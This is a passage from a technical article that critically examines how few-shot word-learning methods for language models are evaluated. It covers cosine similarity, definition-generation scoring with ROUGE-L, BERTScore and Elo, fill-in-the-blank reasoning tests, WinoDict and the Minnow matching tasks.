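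Buck and Vlachos repeated the biomedical test. For words with two occurrences, random vectors scored 0.723 and HiCE's vectors 0.712, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only one method in one setting was significantly better than random, and only by 0.007. A labelling system can often work out from the rest of the sentence that a word names a protein, so it may barely need the word's own vector. These tasks are therefore a weak test of whether cosine predicts how well a model can use a word. A stronger test would compute the cosine of each new vector with its reference, have a language model define the same words or use them in sentences, and check whether the closer vectors give better answers.

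Teehan and colleagues come closest to that with a current language model. They used HiCE and the additive method as baselines in LLaMA-2 and prompted it to define the new words. Both methods had done respectably on the chimeras, but the definitions were often incoherent, with repetitive text or unrelated words and characters.

The gibberish definitions may come from the conversion between models rather than from a flaw in cosine scores. Word2Vec vectors have a few hundred numbers, and LLaMA-2 7B uses 4,096 per token, so a Word2Vec vector must be converted before LLaMA can use it. Teehan and colleagues note that such vectors don't map easily into a language model's space, so the conversion could ruin a good vector. One could test this by converting the full Word2Vec vector of a familiar word, such as *pendant*, in the same way and asking LLaMA to define it. If that definition were also gibberish,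 the conversion would be at fault, and we would learn little about HiCE from the result. If LLaMA defined *pendant* correctly, the problem would be in the vectors built from few examples, and their high similarity scores would have been misleading.

Even a perfect similarity score would also leave much of a word's meaning untested. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) argues that language systems were already fairly good models of how similar people find words, but fell short on much else that belongs to meaning, such as how words connect to what people perceive, want and do. Someone who knows that a trunnick is rather like a puddle may not know that it comes from an umbrella or that the caretaker will want it mopped up.

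### What similarity is still good for

Cosine still has advantages. An ordinary computer can compare a new word with a quarter of a million others in a moment. The same two vectors always give the same number, whereas a model's definition can change with the wording of the prompt, and someone has to grade it. A rank among 259,376 words is also a finer scale than right or wrong, so it can show a small improvement in a method long before the method produces a usable definition.

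Cosine similarity is safest when the things compared are alike. *Sentence Embeddings as an intermediate target in end-to-end summarisation* (2025) found that, in automatic summarising, cosine was useful for comparing two similar systems but gave too much credit to a baseline that averaged the vectors in a document. Additive word vectors are also averages, so their cosine scores may also be too high. When two versions of HiCE are tested on the same words in the same space, a dominant dimension or an odd human rating affects both, so it is less likely to determine which version scores higher.

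Teehan and colleagues reject cosine similarity as a test but found it useful in training. They penalised differences between LLaMA's predictions with the new token and its predictions with the original word. They also penalised the cosine distance between the vectors LLaMA produced for the rest of the passage in the two cases. This second penalty compares the two words' effects on the passage, so their own embeddings don't have to be close. Without it, accuracy on their fill-in-the-blank test with four example sentences fell from 44.5% to 37.1%.

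## Definition generation: asking the model what the word means

If a vector captures what *puddle* means, it should contain enough information to write a definition of *puddle*. Noraset and colleagues used this idea in *Definition Modeling* (2016) to train a network that turns word vectors into dictionary definitions. They wanted a way to inspect the vectors, because a person can see what is missing from a definition but not from a list of 400 numbers.

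Teehan and colleagues use the same idea to test new words. LLaMA-2 can already write definitions, so they only have to add the new token and ask the model to define it. The test also suits newly coined words like *trunnick*, which have no reference vector, because whoever coined the word can write a reference definition in a minute.

### From example sentence to definition

The test is called CoLLEGe-DefGen, and it works like this:

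1. Teehan and colleagues chose 954 words and phrases from WordNet, a large database of English words.
2. They had GPT-4 write example sentences for each word "without defining it or making it obvious what the word means". When they left out this condition, many of the sentences simply rephrased the definition.
3. They replaced the word with a new token, and the method under test learned the token from one, two or three of the sentences.
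4. They gave LLaMA-2 the prompt "The word ___ is defined as", with the new token in the gap.
5. The model goes on writing indefinitely, so they kept only the first sentence.

With CoLLEGe, LLaMA has only the embedding to go on. Here are three of its answers, each from a single example sentence (the table shortens the sentences and the longer definitions):

| Word | Example sentence | Generated definition | Reference definition |
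|---|---|---|---|
| willies | A creaking attic door and flickering candles would give anyone the ___. | a feeling of unease, usually in the stomach, caused by anxiety or fear | feelings of uneasiness |
| acupressure | A therapist applied ___ to points on her body to relieve her migraines. | a substance used to heal or soothe part of the body | treatment by pressing on certain points of the body |
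| omentum | During abdominal surgery, the surgeon moved the ___ aside. | an operation that brings part of the intestine out through the abdominal wall | a fold of the membrane that lines the abdomen |

The definition of *willies* is right. The one for *acupressure* is wrong but sensible, because a therapist could just as well apply an ointment. The one for *omentum* is a worse mistake. It doesn't fit the sentence, because a surgeon can't move an operation aside, and the model seems to have picked up little more than the topic.

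When an embedding carries too little information, LLaMA generates stock definitions. Teehan and colleagues found that the most common is "a person who is not a member of a particular group or class", followed by a place of shelter, an annoying person and "a noun". They all look like dictionary entries, and "a noun" is true of *omentum*.

The other methods often failed to produce a definition. For *horsecar*, an early streetcar, token tuning produced only "follows." and HiCE produced a string of quotation marks and the words *a* and *word*. Plain prompting produced another sentence about nineteenth-century Boston.

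### ROUGE-L: counting shared words

Nobody wants to read thousands of definitions by hand, so Teehan and colleagues score them automatically. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both definitions in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, the generated definition *m* and the reference *n*, then precision is *L*/*m*, recall is *L*/*n*, and the score combines the two:

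$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The correct definition of *willies* has 13 words and its reference has three. The only word they share is "of", so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{13 + 3} = 0.125$$

Now take *Lindera*, a group of aromatic shrubs and trees. From a sentence about yellow blooms in a wetland, the model described "a plant of the genus Ficus", in other words a fig, with milky sap and edible fruit. This is wrong. But the definition has 15 words, the reference has 14, and both contain "of" followed later by "and":

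$$\frac{2 \times 2}{15 + 14} = 0.138$$

The wrong definition scores higher than the correct one. The full wording of the half-right definition of *acupressure* shares "to", "the" and "body" with the full reference, which gives a score of 0.2. The model's usual stock definition, the person who is not a member of a particular group, would also have scored 0.125 for *willies*, since it too has 13 words and contains one "of".

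These scores are based on exact word matches. Many programs have an option to strip word endings first, called stemming, which can change which of two definitions scores higher. With stemming, "feeling" matches "feelings", the score for *willies* rises to 0.25, and the correct definition scores higher than the wrong one. Length also limits the score, so a 13-word answer can't score above 0.375 against a three-word reference, even if it contains the whole reference.

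A good definition may share no words with the reference definition. *Automatically Generated Definitions and their utility for Modeling Word Meaning* (Periti, Alfter and Tahmasebi, 2024) gives the example of *revitalize*. The reference is "Restore strength", and the paper's model generated "Give new life or energy to", which has a ROUGE-L score of zero.

Averaging over 954 words removes some of this noise, and a method that usually produces gibberish will score lower than one that usually produces English. On a scale of 0 to 100, CoLLEGe averaged 17.8, prompting 15.5 and token tuning less than 8. That ranking is believable, but CoLLEGe's average is only four points above the fig's score.

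### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with cosines. A model such as BERT turns every token of both definitions into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each generated token is then paired with the reference token most like it, and the other way round. With the vectors scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine, the formulas given in *QAScore* (2022) are

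$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\; g_i \cdot r_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\; g_i \cdot r_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the *g* are the vectors of the generated definition and the *r* those of the reference. "Unease" and "uneasiness" now count as close, which fixes the worst fault of ROUGE-L.

But BERTScore is still an average of cosines, and these can be high even for unrelated texts. According to PyPI's *BERTScore* page, where programmers download the software, the range of scores is "exceedingly small" with one common family of models, and good and bad texts get very similar numbers. The paper that introduced the measure, *BERTScore* (2019), offers a correction. Its authors paired up random sentences a million times, took the average score *b* of these unrelated pairs, and used it as the new zero:

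$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

The correction makes scores easier to read but leaves every ranking as it was. Teehan and colleagues evidently report uncorrected scores, averaged over one, two and three example sentences:

| Method | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLEGe | 84.8 | 17.8 | 1066 |
| Prompting | 82.5 | 15.5 | 1032 |
| Additive | 80.1 | 11.7 | 967 |
| HiCE | 76.7 | 8.0 | 976 |
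| Token tuning, one step | 75.2 | 7.7 | 981 |
| Token tuning, two steps | 75.2 | 7.6 | 978 |

Token tuning scored 75.2 out of 100 even though its outputs were often incoherent. The best method in the table scored less than ten points higher, so a gap of two points is a fair part of the usable range. If we rescale the scores so that 75.2 becomes zero and 100 stays the maximum, CoLLEGe scores 39 and prompting 29.

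### Elo: letting a model choose

The third score needs no reference definition. Teehan and colleagues took a word, picked one of CoLLEGe's competitors at random, and asked GPT-3.5 which of the two definitions was best for the word or whether they tied. They shuffled the options each time. They then turned the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the two formulas. The ratings of A and B give A's expected score, and after each match A's rating moves towards the actual result:

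$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a tie usually counts as a half. *K* determines how far a single match can move a rating. If two models start at 1000 and *K* is 16, the winner of their first match rises to 1008 and the loser drops to 992.

All the methods started at a rating of 1000. CoLLEGe finished at 1066 and prompting at 1032, which gives CoLLEGe an expected score of about 55% against prompting. Its expected score against one-step token tuning, which finished at 981, is only about 62%. That is hard to believe, because anyone comparing a real definition with "follows." should prefer the definition nearly every time. An expected score of 95% would take a gap of more than 500 points. Most likely, the ratings were still far from settling when the matches ended. GPT-3.5 may also have often chosen more or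 less at random, in which case more matches wouldn't have helped. We would need the value of *K* and the number of wins to tell which explanation is right.

The ratings rank the four weakest entries in the table in the exact reverse order of their BERTScores, with the additive method last instead of first, but this ranking is unreliable. The four ratings lie within 14 points of one another, and some have a reported uncertainty of 18. These methods were also never compared with each other directly, because every match included CoLLEGe.

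More generally, Boubdir and colleagues show that a language model's final Elo rating depends on the order of its matches. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but a finished model's skill doesn't change. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models and then shuffled the results. When the better model won 60% of the time, its rating stayed safely ahead. With win rates close to 50%, a single ordering often failed to separate the models, and a large *K* made this worse. In one simulation with three models, the second-best model ended up with a higher rating than the best. They advise averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings. The 55% for CoLLEGe against prompting is in this uncertain range. A simple count of wins, losses and ties avoids the problem because it is the same in any order.

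### Minnow's wins and what the judge knew

Wang and colleagues report such a count for Minnow, using the same dataset after removing four duplicates and repairing some faulty replacements. Llama-3 8B wrote one definition of each word before Minnow training and one after it, and GPT-4o chose between them. They ran the comparison with the pretrained model and with a version that developers had also trained to follow instructions. They generated definitions both by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and by sampling, which draws at random from the likely ones.

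| Version of Llama-3 8B | Decoding | Unadapted wins | Minnow wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | greedy | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Pretrained | sampled | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| Instruction-tuned | greedy | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Instruction-tuned | sampled | 33% | 28% | 39% |

A lead of 39% to 29% over some 950 words is unlikely to be luck, but its cause is less clear. The unadapted model saw "wug" in place of the new word. The psychologist Jean Berko used "wug" in 1958 as the name of an imaginary creature in a famous test of children's grammar. In one example, "wug" replaced *soothing* in a sentence about an air conditioner that "provided a wug soundtrack" for a nap, and the model defined it as "a small, furry, brown creature that lives in trees". Minnow used a token without any such associations, so part of its lead may only show that "wug" was a bad placeholder.

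BERTScore barely reflects any of this. With one example sentence, the pretrained model scored 85.1 before Minnow training and 85.4 after, while its ROUGE-L score rose from 14.9 to 18.7.

The judge's instructions matter too. For definitions, GPT-4o saw the real word and the two candidates but none of the example sentences, so it had to rely on what it already knew about the word. In one example, a greedy businessman "felt bound by a ___ to maintain ethical practices". The Minnow model wrote "a promise or agreement to do something", which is a good inference. But the missing phrase is *categorical imperative*, and a judge who has read about Kant will mark the answer down for leaving out that the obligation is unconditional, which no reader could have inferred from the sentence.

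This kind of judge rewards definitions that match the dictionary, whether or not the example sentences support them, but a test of word learning should measure what the model inferred from those sentences. The method also fails for a word such as *trunnick*, because the judge has no information about it. A better method would give the judge the example sentences and a reference definition, and replace the real word with a placeholder. Wang and colleagues do most of this in another test, where GPT-4o gets the example sentences with "dax" as the placeholder and chooses the better new sentence.

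### When the sentences don't settle the meaning

Hiding the word doesn't help if the example sentence fits many meanings. Teehan and colleagues had GPT-4 write sentences that don't make the meaning obvious. The one for *Lindera* mentions yellow blooms in a wetland, which isn't enough to work out that the word means an aromatic shrub from Asia and North America. The best possible answer is "a yellow-flowering plant that grows in wet places", and a scorer who compares that with the reference definition will find most of the details missing.

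The Oxford dataset, which both papers use as a second test, contains even harder cases. It has 12,232 words, each with one dictionary definition and one example sentence. Wang and colleagues could not find the word in any form in 12% of the sentences. For example, the sentence for *stretch* is "extend the tv antenna". A model could define the word correctly here only if it had already learned the answer, and one of the models appeared to have done so.

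A low score can mean that the model learned badly or that the example sentences gave it little to learn from. The simplest way to separate the two is to give people the same sentences and score their definitions in the same way. CoLLEGe's BERTScore of 84.8 on CoLLEGe-DefGen would be excellent if people scored 86, but not if they scored 95. Giving the model more example sentences should also help, although it doesn't always. CoLLEGe defined *opera company* as a person skilled in dancing after seeing two sentences about harmonies, rehearsals and a full auditorium.

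### Models trained to write definitions

Models trained only to write definitions make a useful comparison. Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation*, trained versions of Google's FLAN-T5 on entries from WordNet, the Oxford Dictionary and Wiktionary. The model reads an example sentence followed by a question such as "What is the definition of draftee?" and writes a definition, here "a person who is being enlisted in the armed forces". Training raised the largest version's ROUGE-L on WordNet from 12.7 to 52.2 and its BERTScore from 86.7 to 92.2.

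Teehan and colleagues gave these models the CoLLEGe-DefGen sentences with a new token in place of the word, and compared them with CoLLEGe on one example each. CoLLEGe had the highest ROUGE-L score, 16.5 against 13.2 for the best FLAN-T5 model, but the lowest BERTScore, 83.5 against 83.7 to 85.0 for the three FLAN-T5 models. On the Oxford data, the BERTScores of all four models were within half a point of each other. These scores don't clearly favor either approach, but CoLLEGe had no special training in writing definitions, so performing about as well as models that did is a respectable result.

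The specialist models' scores fall sharply when the real word is removed. With real words in the Oxford sentences, Giulianelli and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 38.7 for their largest model. Wang and colleagues ran that model on Oxford sentences with "wug" in place of the word and got 19.4. Teehan and colleagues used a new token instead and got 14.0. These last two figures should be about the same, so differences in set-up must explain some of the drop. But about half of the original score seems to have come from seeing the word itself.

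Segonne and Mickus (2023), in a paper also called *Definition Modeling*, found one way this can happen. They trained a model called BART to write definitions and expected it to do worse on rare words, but its average scores were a little higher on them. Rare words often have familiar parts, and the model had learned to rearrange them. It defined *clacky* as "Resembling or characteristic of clacking", which is correct and requires no idea of what clacking is. More than a third of the 800 definitions they examined followed patterns like this. When they retrained the model with the words being defined removed from the sentences, its score on BLEU, another measure of shared words, fell from 9.1 to 5.6. Segonne and Mickus conclude that a model can write acceptable definitions "with little to no semantics", and doubt that the task is a good test of word vectors. Their argument applies much less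 to CoLLEGe-DefGen, because a new token has no parts to rearrange.

Overlap scores also tend to be higher when a model has learned the style of the dictionary it is tested on. Periti and colleagues trained two Llama models, both called LlamaDictionary, on the same three dictionaries. The Llama-3 version scored 0.40 by ROUGE-L on held-out entries from WordNet and Oxford. On Urban Dictionary and Wikipedia, which it had not been trained on, it scored 0.18, while its BERTScore dropped only from 0.889 to 0.849. Periti and colleagues attribute the fall partly to correct definitions in different words and partly to Llama's safety training, which discourages the foul language common in Urban Dictionary.

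### Whether the scores agree with people

A score is useful if it ranks definitions the way careful readers do. Segonne and Mickus rated their 800 definitions from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.37 for fluency and 2.69 for factual accuracy. For *suki*, a martial arts term for an opening in the opponent's defence, the model wrote "A blow made by a sword to the chest", which is fluent but wrong. BERTScore and ROUGE-L each had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the accuracy ratings.

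Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert (2025), in *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages*, got similar results for Belarusian. A native speaker rated definitions of 77 words for how well they conveyed the meaning. These ratings correlated most strongly with chrF++ (0.40), which compares short runs of letters, so a related word with a different ending still raises the score. The correlation was 0.26 for BERTScore and 0.13 for BLEU. Fluency was again a poor guide to informativeness. A model trained on 1% of the data scored 0.78 for fluency and 0.32 for informativeness, and with all the data it scored 0.86 and 0.60. One of the less informative definitions described the word for a waiter's tips as a Belarusian fine "paid with tea".

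One problem is that a word can have many correct definitions. *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4's definitions with Merriam-Webster's and examined the 50 pairs whose vectors were furthest apart. GPT-4 recognised 48 of the words, and all but one of its definitions for those words matched the dictionary's main sense. The reference definitions can be flawed too. In *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025), human judges also rated the dictionaries' definitions, and some dictionaries did noticeably worse than others.

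A model judge with clear instructions agrees with people much better. Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Lexicography*, had GPT-4o define about a hundred ordinary Japanese words. GPT-5.5 and three people then scored the results against reference definitions that a professional lexicographer had checked. The judges did not just say which definition they liked. They had to work out, for example, what share of the generated senses appeared in the reference (precision) and what share of the reference senses appeared in the generated definition (recall). Ide and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that two scorers rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order:

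| Scorers compared | Kendall's τ, overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and people | 0.674 |
| Two people | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people | 0.556 |
| BERTScore and people | 0.329 |
| BLEU and people | 0.312 |

Excluding ties, GPT-5.5 ordered about 84% of pairs the way a person did and BERTScore about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between two people would probably have been lower if Ide and colleagues had not dropped a fourth person who disagreed with the rest. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.5 had a τ of 0.539 with people on recall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 0.256. A good result for one judge therefore doesn't validate another, especially not the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o judges in the word-learning papers, which had no reference or criteria.

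These instructions also cover vague definitions. A judge comparing two definitions can easily prefer "a kind of liquid" to a detailed definition with one mistake. Ide and colleagues treat a very vague sense as missing from the reference, so it loses marks for precision. Kazakouskaya and colleagues gave half marks to a definition that was too broad. Either rule would work for new words, as long as the tester states it in advance.

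### Finding the word from its definition

Another way to catch a vague definition is to see whether a reader can tell which word it belongs to. Finding a word from its description is called the reverse dictionary task, and it is usually meant to help writers and language learners find a word they can't think of (*GEAR*, 2024). Language models have become good at it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), LLaMA-2 13B found the right word for 74% of the descriptions in a standard test set, compared with 43% for an older model with special training. Language models also seem to use the whole description. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), scrambling the word order affected Llama-3 70B's answers, which would not happen if it were relying only on keywords.

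These studies tested the reader with definitions that people had written. To test the writer, a tester could give the generated definitions to a good reader and keep that reader fixed. This would work for CoLLEGe-DefGen because its new words are disguised real words. "A person who is not a member of a particular group or class" would lead the reader to guess *outsider*, and would score nothing if the hidden word was anything else. The test might be too strict with *willies*, since the definition's feeling of unease "usually in the stomach" sounds more like *butterflies*. The tester would have to decide whether near-synonyms count.

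Readers don't know the word *trunnick*, so the closest they could come to naming it is *puddle*. The tester could instead show the reader the generated definition and four sets of example sentences, each with a different new word blanked out, and ask which set the definition fits. The difficulty depends on the other three sets. "Some kind of liquid" is enough to identify a trunnick if the others are about a feeling, a fungus and a streetcar, but the definition has to mention the umbrella if they are about a dripping tap, a spilt drink and a leaking roof. Testing the same reader on the reference definitions would show the highest score to expect, and testing it on the stock definitions would show the lowest.

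## Fill-in-the-blank reasoning: choosing where the word belongs

Definitions need graders, and graders disagree, but a computer can mark a fill-in-the-blank question because its answer is fixed in advance. Teehan and colleagues therefore built a second test, CoLLEGe-GRE, from practice questions for the American graduate admissions exam.

In one question, Mary's former classmates are taken aback by her ___ behaviour at a reunion, because at school she was always in trouble for exuberant outbursts and playful antics. The options are *gregarious*, *discourteous*, *obsequious*, *reticent* and *scurrilous*.

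The answer is *reticent*. The classmates were surprised, so Mary must have behaved differently than before. She used to be loud, so the missing word must describe someone quiet. A reader who only matched topics would probably choose *gregarious*, which suits the outbursts, or *discourteous*, which suits the trouble they caused.

### How the test works

1. Teehan and colleagues took 44 questions with a single blank from a 2019 Kaplan preparation book.
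2. They replaced every option with a new token, so Mary's question offers five unknown words.
3. The method under test learned each token from one to four example sentences, which GPT-4 had written.
4. They put each token in the blank in turn, which gave five complete sentences about Mary.
5. LLaMA-2 7B computed the log probability of each sentence, and the highest one counted as its answer.
6. They repeated this ten times with different example sentences and averaged the accuracy.

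An invented example sentence for *reticent* might be "Grandfather was ___ about the war and changed the subject whenever we asked." The sentence is unrelated to reunions, so the model has to infer from it that the word describes someone who says little, and then combine that with the reasoning about Mary.

Other questions have two right answers among six options. In one, a firefighter rushes into a burning house while his colleagues, more wary of the ___ structure, stay outside. The answers are *precarious* and *tottering*. The model's answer is the two sentences with the highest log probabilities, and it gets no credit for finding only one of the right words. Human candidates can also use a clue from the exam instructions, which say that the two finished sentences should be similar in meaning. The model's answer doesn't depend on this clue, because each sentence is scored separately.

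### Scores and chance

Guessing gets a one-answer question right one time in five. Six options can form 15 pairs, so guessing gets a two-answer question right one time in 15. Teehan and colleagues put chance at 8.1% overall, which implies that only about five of the 44 questions have one answer:

$$\frac{5}{44}\cdot\frac{1}{5} + \frac{39}{44}\cdot\frac{1}{15} \approx 0.08$$

Mary's question is therefore unusual. On typical questions, a model that always found one right word and guessed the other would score only 20%, so a model with a low score may still know a fair amount.

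| Method | 1 example | 4 examples | Definition and 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tuning, one step | 6.8% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Additive | 13.6% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| HiCE | 11.5% | 16.1% | 10.6% |
| Prompting | 13.9% | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| CoLLEGe | 35.0% | 44.5% | 49.3% |

With the real words in place of the new tokens, LLaMA-2 scored 75%. Teehan and colleagues treat this as the upper bound, since a model that can't follow the reasoning about Mary will fail however well it has learned *reticent*. With four examples, CoLLEGe covers a little over half of the distance from chance to 75%, and prompting about a fifth. (Putting the sentences in the prompt as well made CoLLEGe's score worse.)

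Token tuning scored 6.8%, or three questions out of 44, which is slightly below chance. It got three right in every trial, whether it had one example or four and whichever sentences it saw. One or two training steps evidently changed the embeddings too little to affect which option ranked first.

### What the log probability includes

Call the text before the blank *a*, the new token *w* and the text after the blank *b*. The log probability of the whole sentence is then

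$$\log P(a, w, b) = \log P(a) + \log P(w \mid a) + \log P(b \mid a, w)$$

The first term is the same for every option. The second is the log probability of the new token, which depends on the token's output embedding. The third measures how well the rest of the sentence follows once the model has read the token, which depends on the token's input embedding.

In Mary's question, the only clue LLaMA has before the blank is that her former classmates were taken aback by her. The outbursts come later, and without them *discourteous* is a better guess than *reticent*. The second term therefore can't reflect the reasoning that the question calls for, and only the third can provide evidence for the right answer. In the firefighter's question, the burning house and the wary colleagues come before the blank, so the second term is much more useful.

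The second term also depends on how long the output embedding is. Here are some invented numbers for two of Mary's options:

| Part of the sentence | *gregarious* | *reticent* | *reticent*, output embedding 25% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blank | −22 | −22 | −22 |
| The new token | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| After the blank | −61 | −60 | −60 |
| Total | −91 | −92 | −90 |

The rest of the sentence fits *reticent* better, but *gregarious* wins because its token is more probable to begin with. In the last column, the embedding of *reticent* points in the same direction as before but is longer. Suppose its dot product with the model's vector *h* was 8 and the logarithm of the sum over the whole vocabulary is 18, which gives a log probability of 8 − 18 = −10. Making the embedding 25% longer raises the dot product to 10 and the log probability to −8, so *reticent* now wins even though the model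 has learned nothing more about the word.

Teehan and colleagues took two steps that should limit this problem. Their generator scales its vector to a standard size before the final projections, and they initialized those projections so that the new embeddings would start out about as long as LLaMA's own. The same generator also produces the embeddings for all the options, so their lengths should be roughly similar. The problem is worse for the prompting baseline because its tokens have random embeddings. If that includes the output embeddings, the second term is close to random for every option. This may explain some of prompting's low score. A made-up word such as "dax", spelled with tokens that LLaMA already knows, would have been a fairer comparison.

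A tester could correct for a token that is probable everywhere by subtracting its log probability in a neutral sentence, such as "The next word is ___". The tester could also score only the text after the blank, which would suit Mary's question but discard most of the evidence in the firefighter's.

### How much 44 questions can show

Teehan and colleagues report CoLLEGe's score with four examples as 44.5 ± 3.9. The 3.9 describes how much the score varied as they changed the example sentences. It doesn't cover the choice of questions, which were the same 44 each time. For a single run, the standard error from having only *n* questions is

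$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.445 \times 0.555}{44}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes most of the variation due to the example sentences, but about 6.5 points remain. A 95% interval for CoLLEGe's accuracy on questions of this kind therefore runs from roughly 32% to 57%.

CoLLEGe's lead over prompting is 22.7 points, or ten questions, which is too large to attribute to luck, but smaller differences could be luck. Teehan and colleagues also tested versions of CoLLEGe without some parts of its training. One was trained without the passages that lack the new token and without the penalties for departing from LLaMA's original predictions. It scored 42.2%, about one question fewer than the full version. With a definition and two or three examples, it beat the full version by 2.5 and 4.4 points respectively. Teehan and colleagues write that the two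 parts "when combined boost performance significantly". The full version does beat the versions with only one of the parts by 9 to 11 points with four examples, but the comparison with the version that has neither doesn't support the claim.

They also chose the final version of the generator by its score on these same questions, so the 44.5% is probably a little too high. If they had compared ten equally good saved versions, and chance alone spread the scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the ten would on average score 4.6 points above its true level. Prompting has no saved versions to choose from, so its score isn't inflated in this way. The generator would still lead prompting after a correction of that size. Choosing the version on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half would remove the bias, but would leave only 22 questions for the reported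 score.

A tester with few questions can learn more from each one by recording the difference in log probability between the right and wrong answers. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) reports this instead of accuracy for 120 simple blanks, each with one right and one wrong answer. For new tokens, this measure would also reflect differences in embedding length, so the tester would have to correct for those first.

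### WinoDict: puzzles about an invented word

*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of the token's own probability by comparing two sentences that contain the same new word. It starts from Winograd puzzles, which come in pairs. In one well-known pair, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and the verb determines who "they" are. *WINODICT* replaces the verb with an invented word and supplies a dictionary definition. For example, to *plest* is to be scared of something or want to avoid it, and the model has to decide who plested violence.

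They replace "they" with each candidate, *o*₁ or *o*₂, and compare the log probabilities of the ending *y*, given the text *x* before the pronoun:

$$\log P(y \mid x, o_1) - \log P(y \mid x, o_2)$$

Both endings are "plested violence", so if *plest* is an improbable string of letters, it lowers both terms by about the same amount. The set has 496 puzzles, 180 from the original Winograd collection and 316 from WinoGrande, a later, harder collection. Random guessing gets 50% right. The models in the table were given five solved puzzles first.

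| | Winograd, invented word | Winograd, real word | WinoGrande, invented word | WinoGrande, real word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 78.6% | 95.6% | 68.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 72.9% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| PaLM 8B | 59.1% | 87.2% | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| People | 91.7% | 96.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |

The real-word columns show how well each model handles the puzzle itself, so the drop from real to invented words measures how much accuracy it loses by having to learn the word. PaLM 540B, Google's largest model at the time, lost 17 points on both sets, and people lost about 5 and 11. The human figures for invented words are rough because they come from ten volunteers who answered 15 questions each. These models are now several generations old, so the test's design is of more lasting interest than its scores.

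Eisenschlos and colleagues also varied what PaLM 540B learned about the word:

| Information about the word | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Definition before the puzzle | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Definition after the puzzle | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Synonym after the puzzle | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Known word with a new meaning, definition after | 75.6% | 60.4% |

The first row is the most useful because it shows that the model can't solve the puzzles without information about the word. In the synonym row, PaLM recovered more than half of the loss when it only had to replace *plest* with a familiar verb, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in turning a definition into something it could use. In the last row, an existing word is given a new meaning, and its usual meaning seems to have interfered.

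The main results put the definition after the puzzle. This makes the definition part of the ending, so the model is scored on how well it predicts the definition from the story. Eisenschlos and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the arrangement because it gave higher accuracy. But someone who learns a word from a dictionary reads the definition first and then applies it. The row with the definition before the puzzle is closer to that, and its scores are about six points lower.

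A model could also read the definition of *plest*, recognise it as *fear* and solve the original puzzle. That would show that it can find a word from its definition, but not that it can learn a new concept. To check, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 puzzles about meanings for which English has no single word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time (*estrenar* in Spanish). PaLM 540B scored 76%, in line with its other results. That is encouraging, but the standard error with 20 puzzles is nearly 10 points.

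### Minnow: matching a sentence to a word

Wang and colleagues' matching task for Minnow reverses the fill-in-the-blank question by giving the model one sentence and having it choose among four new words. The model's answer is the word whose four example sentences make the new sentence most probable. As in WinoDict, the scored text is the same for every option, so its length and wording can't favour one of them.

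Minnow training raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 78% to 87% with four words to choose from, and from 70% to 81% with eight. The test sentences came from a ten-million-word collection of children's books, conversations, simple articles and similar text. The test set has almost 2,000 words, enough for nearly 500 groups of four, so the standard error is below two points and the improvement is clearly real.

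Wang and colleagues then ran the equivalent of WinoDict's first row, deleting the new word from every sentence and having the unadapted model match what was left. PaLM had dropped to chance without the word, but Llama-3 still scored 70%, presumably by matching topics. Including the new word raised the score by only 8 points.

After Minnow training, the score was 16 points above that 70%. Some of the gain may still come from topic, because training on lists of related sentences could make a model better at spotting related sentences. Testing the trained model again with the words deleted would show how much of the gain comes from topic.

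The word-class test described earlier, on which Minnow raised average accuracy from 64% to 83%, rules out matching by topic. The model might see "A ___ needs two people" for one new word and "She ___ at the group" for another, and then have to decide which word completes "The colonel ___ us to a hotel." The averages hide some lopsided results:

| Choice between | Right answer | Before Minnow | After Minnow |
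|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | noun | 43% | 75% |
| | verb | 99% | 98% |
| Verb and adverb | verb | 85% | 90% |
| | adverb | 21% | 68% |
| Adjective and adverb | adjective | 42% | 57% |
| | adverb | 81% | 88% |

Before training, the model chose the verb in most of the noun–verb questions, even when the sentence needed a noun. A model that always chose the verb would score 100% when the answer is a verb and 0% when it is a noun, so the 99% is weak evidence by itself. Training with Minnow greatly reduced this bias, but on the adjective–adverb questions the model still does only slightly better than chance when the answer is an adjective.

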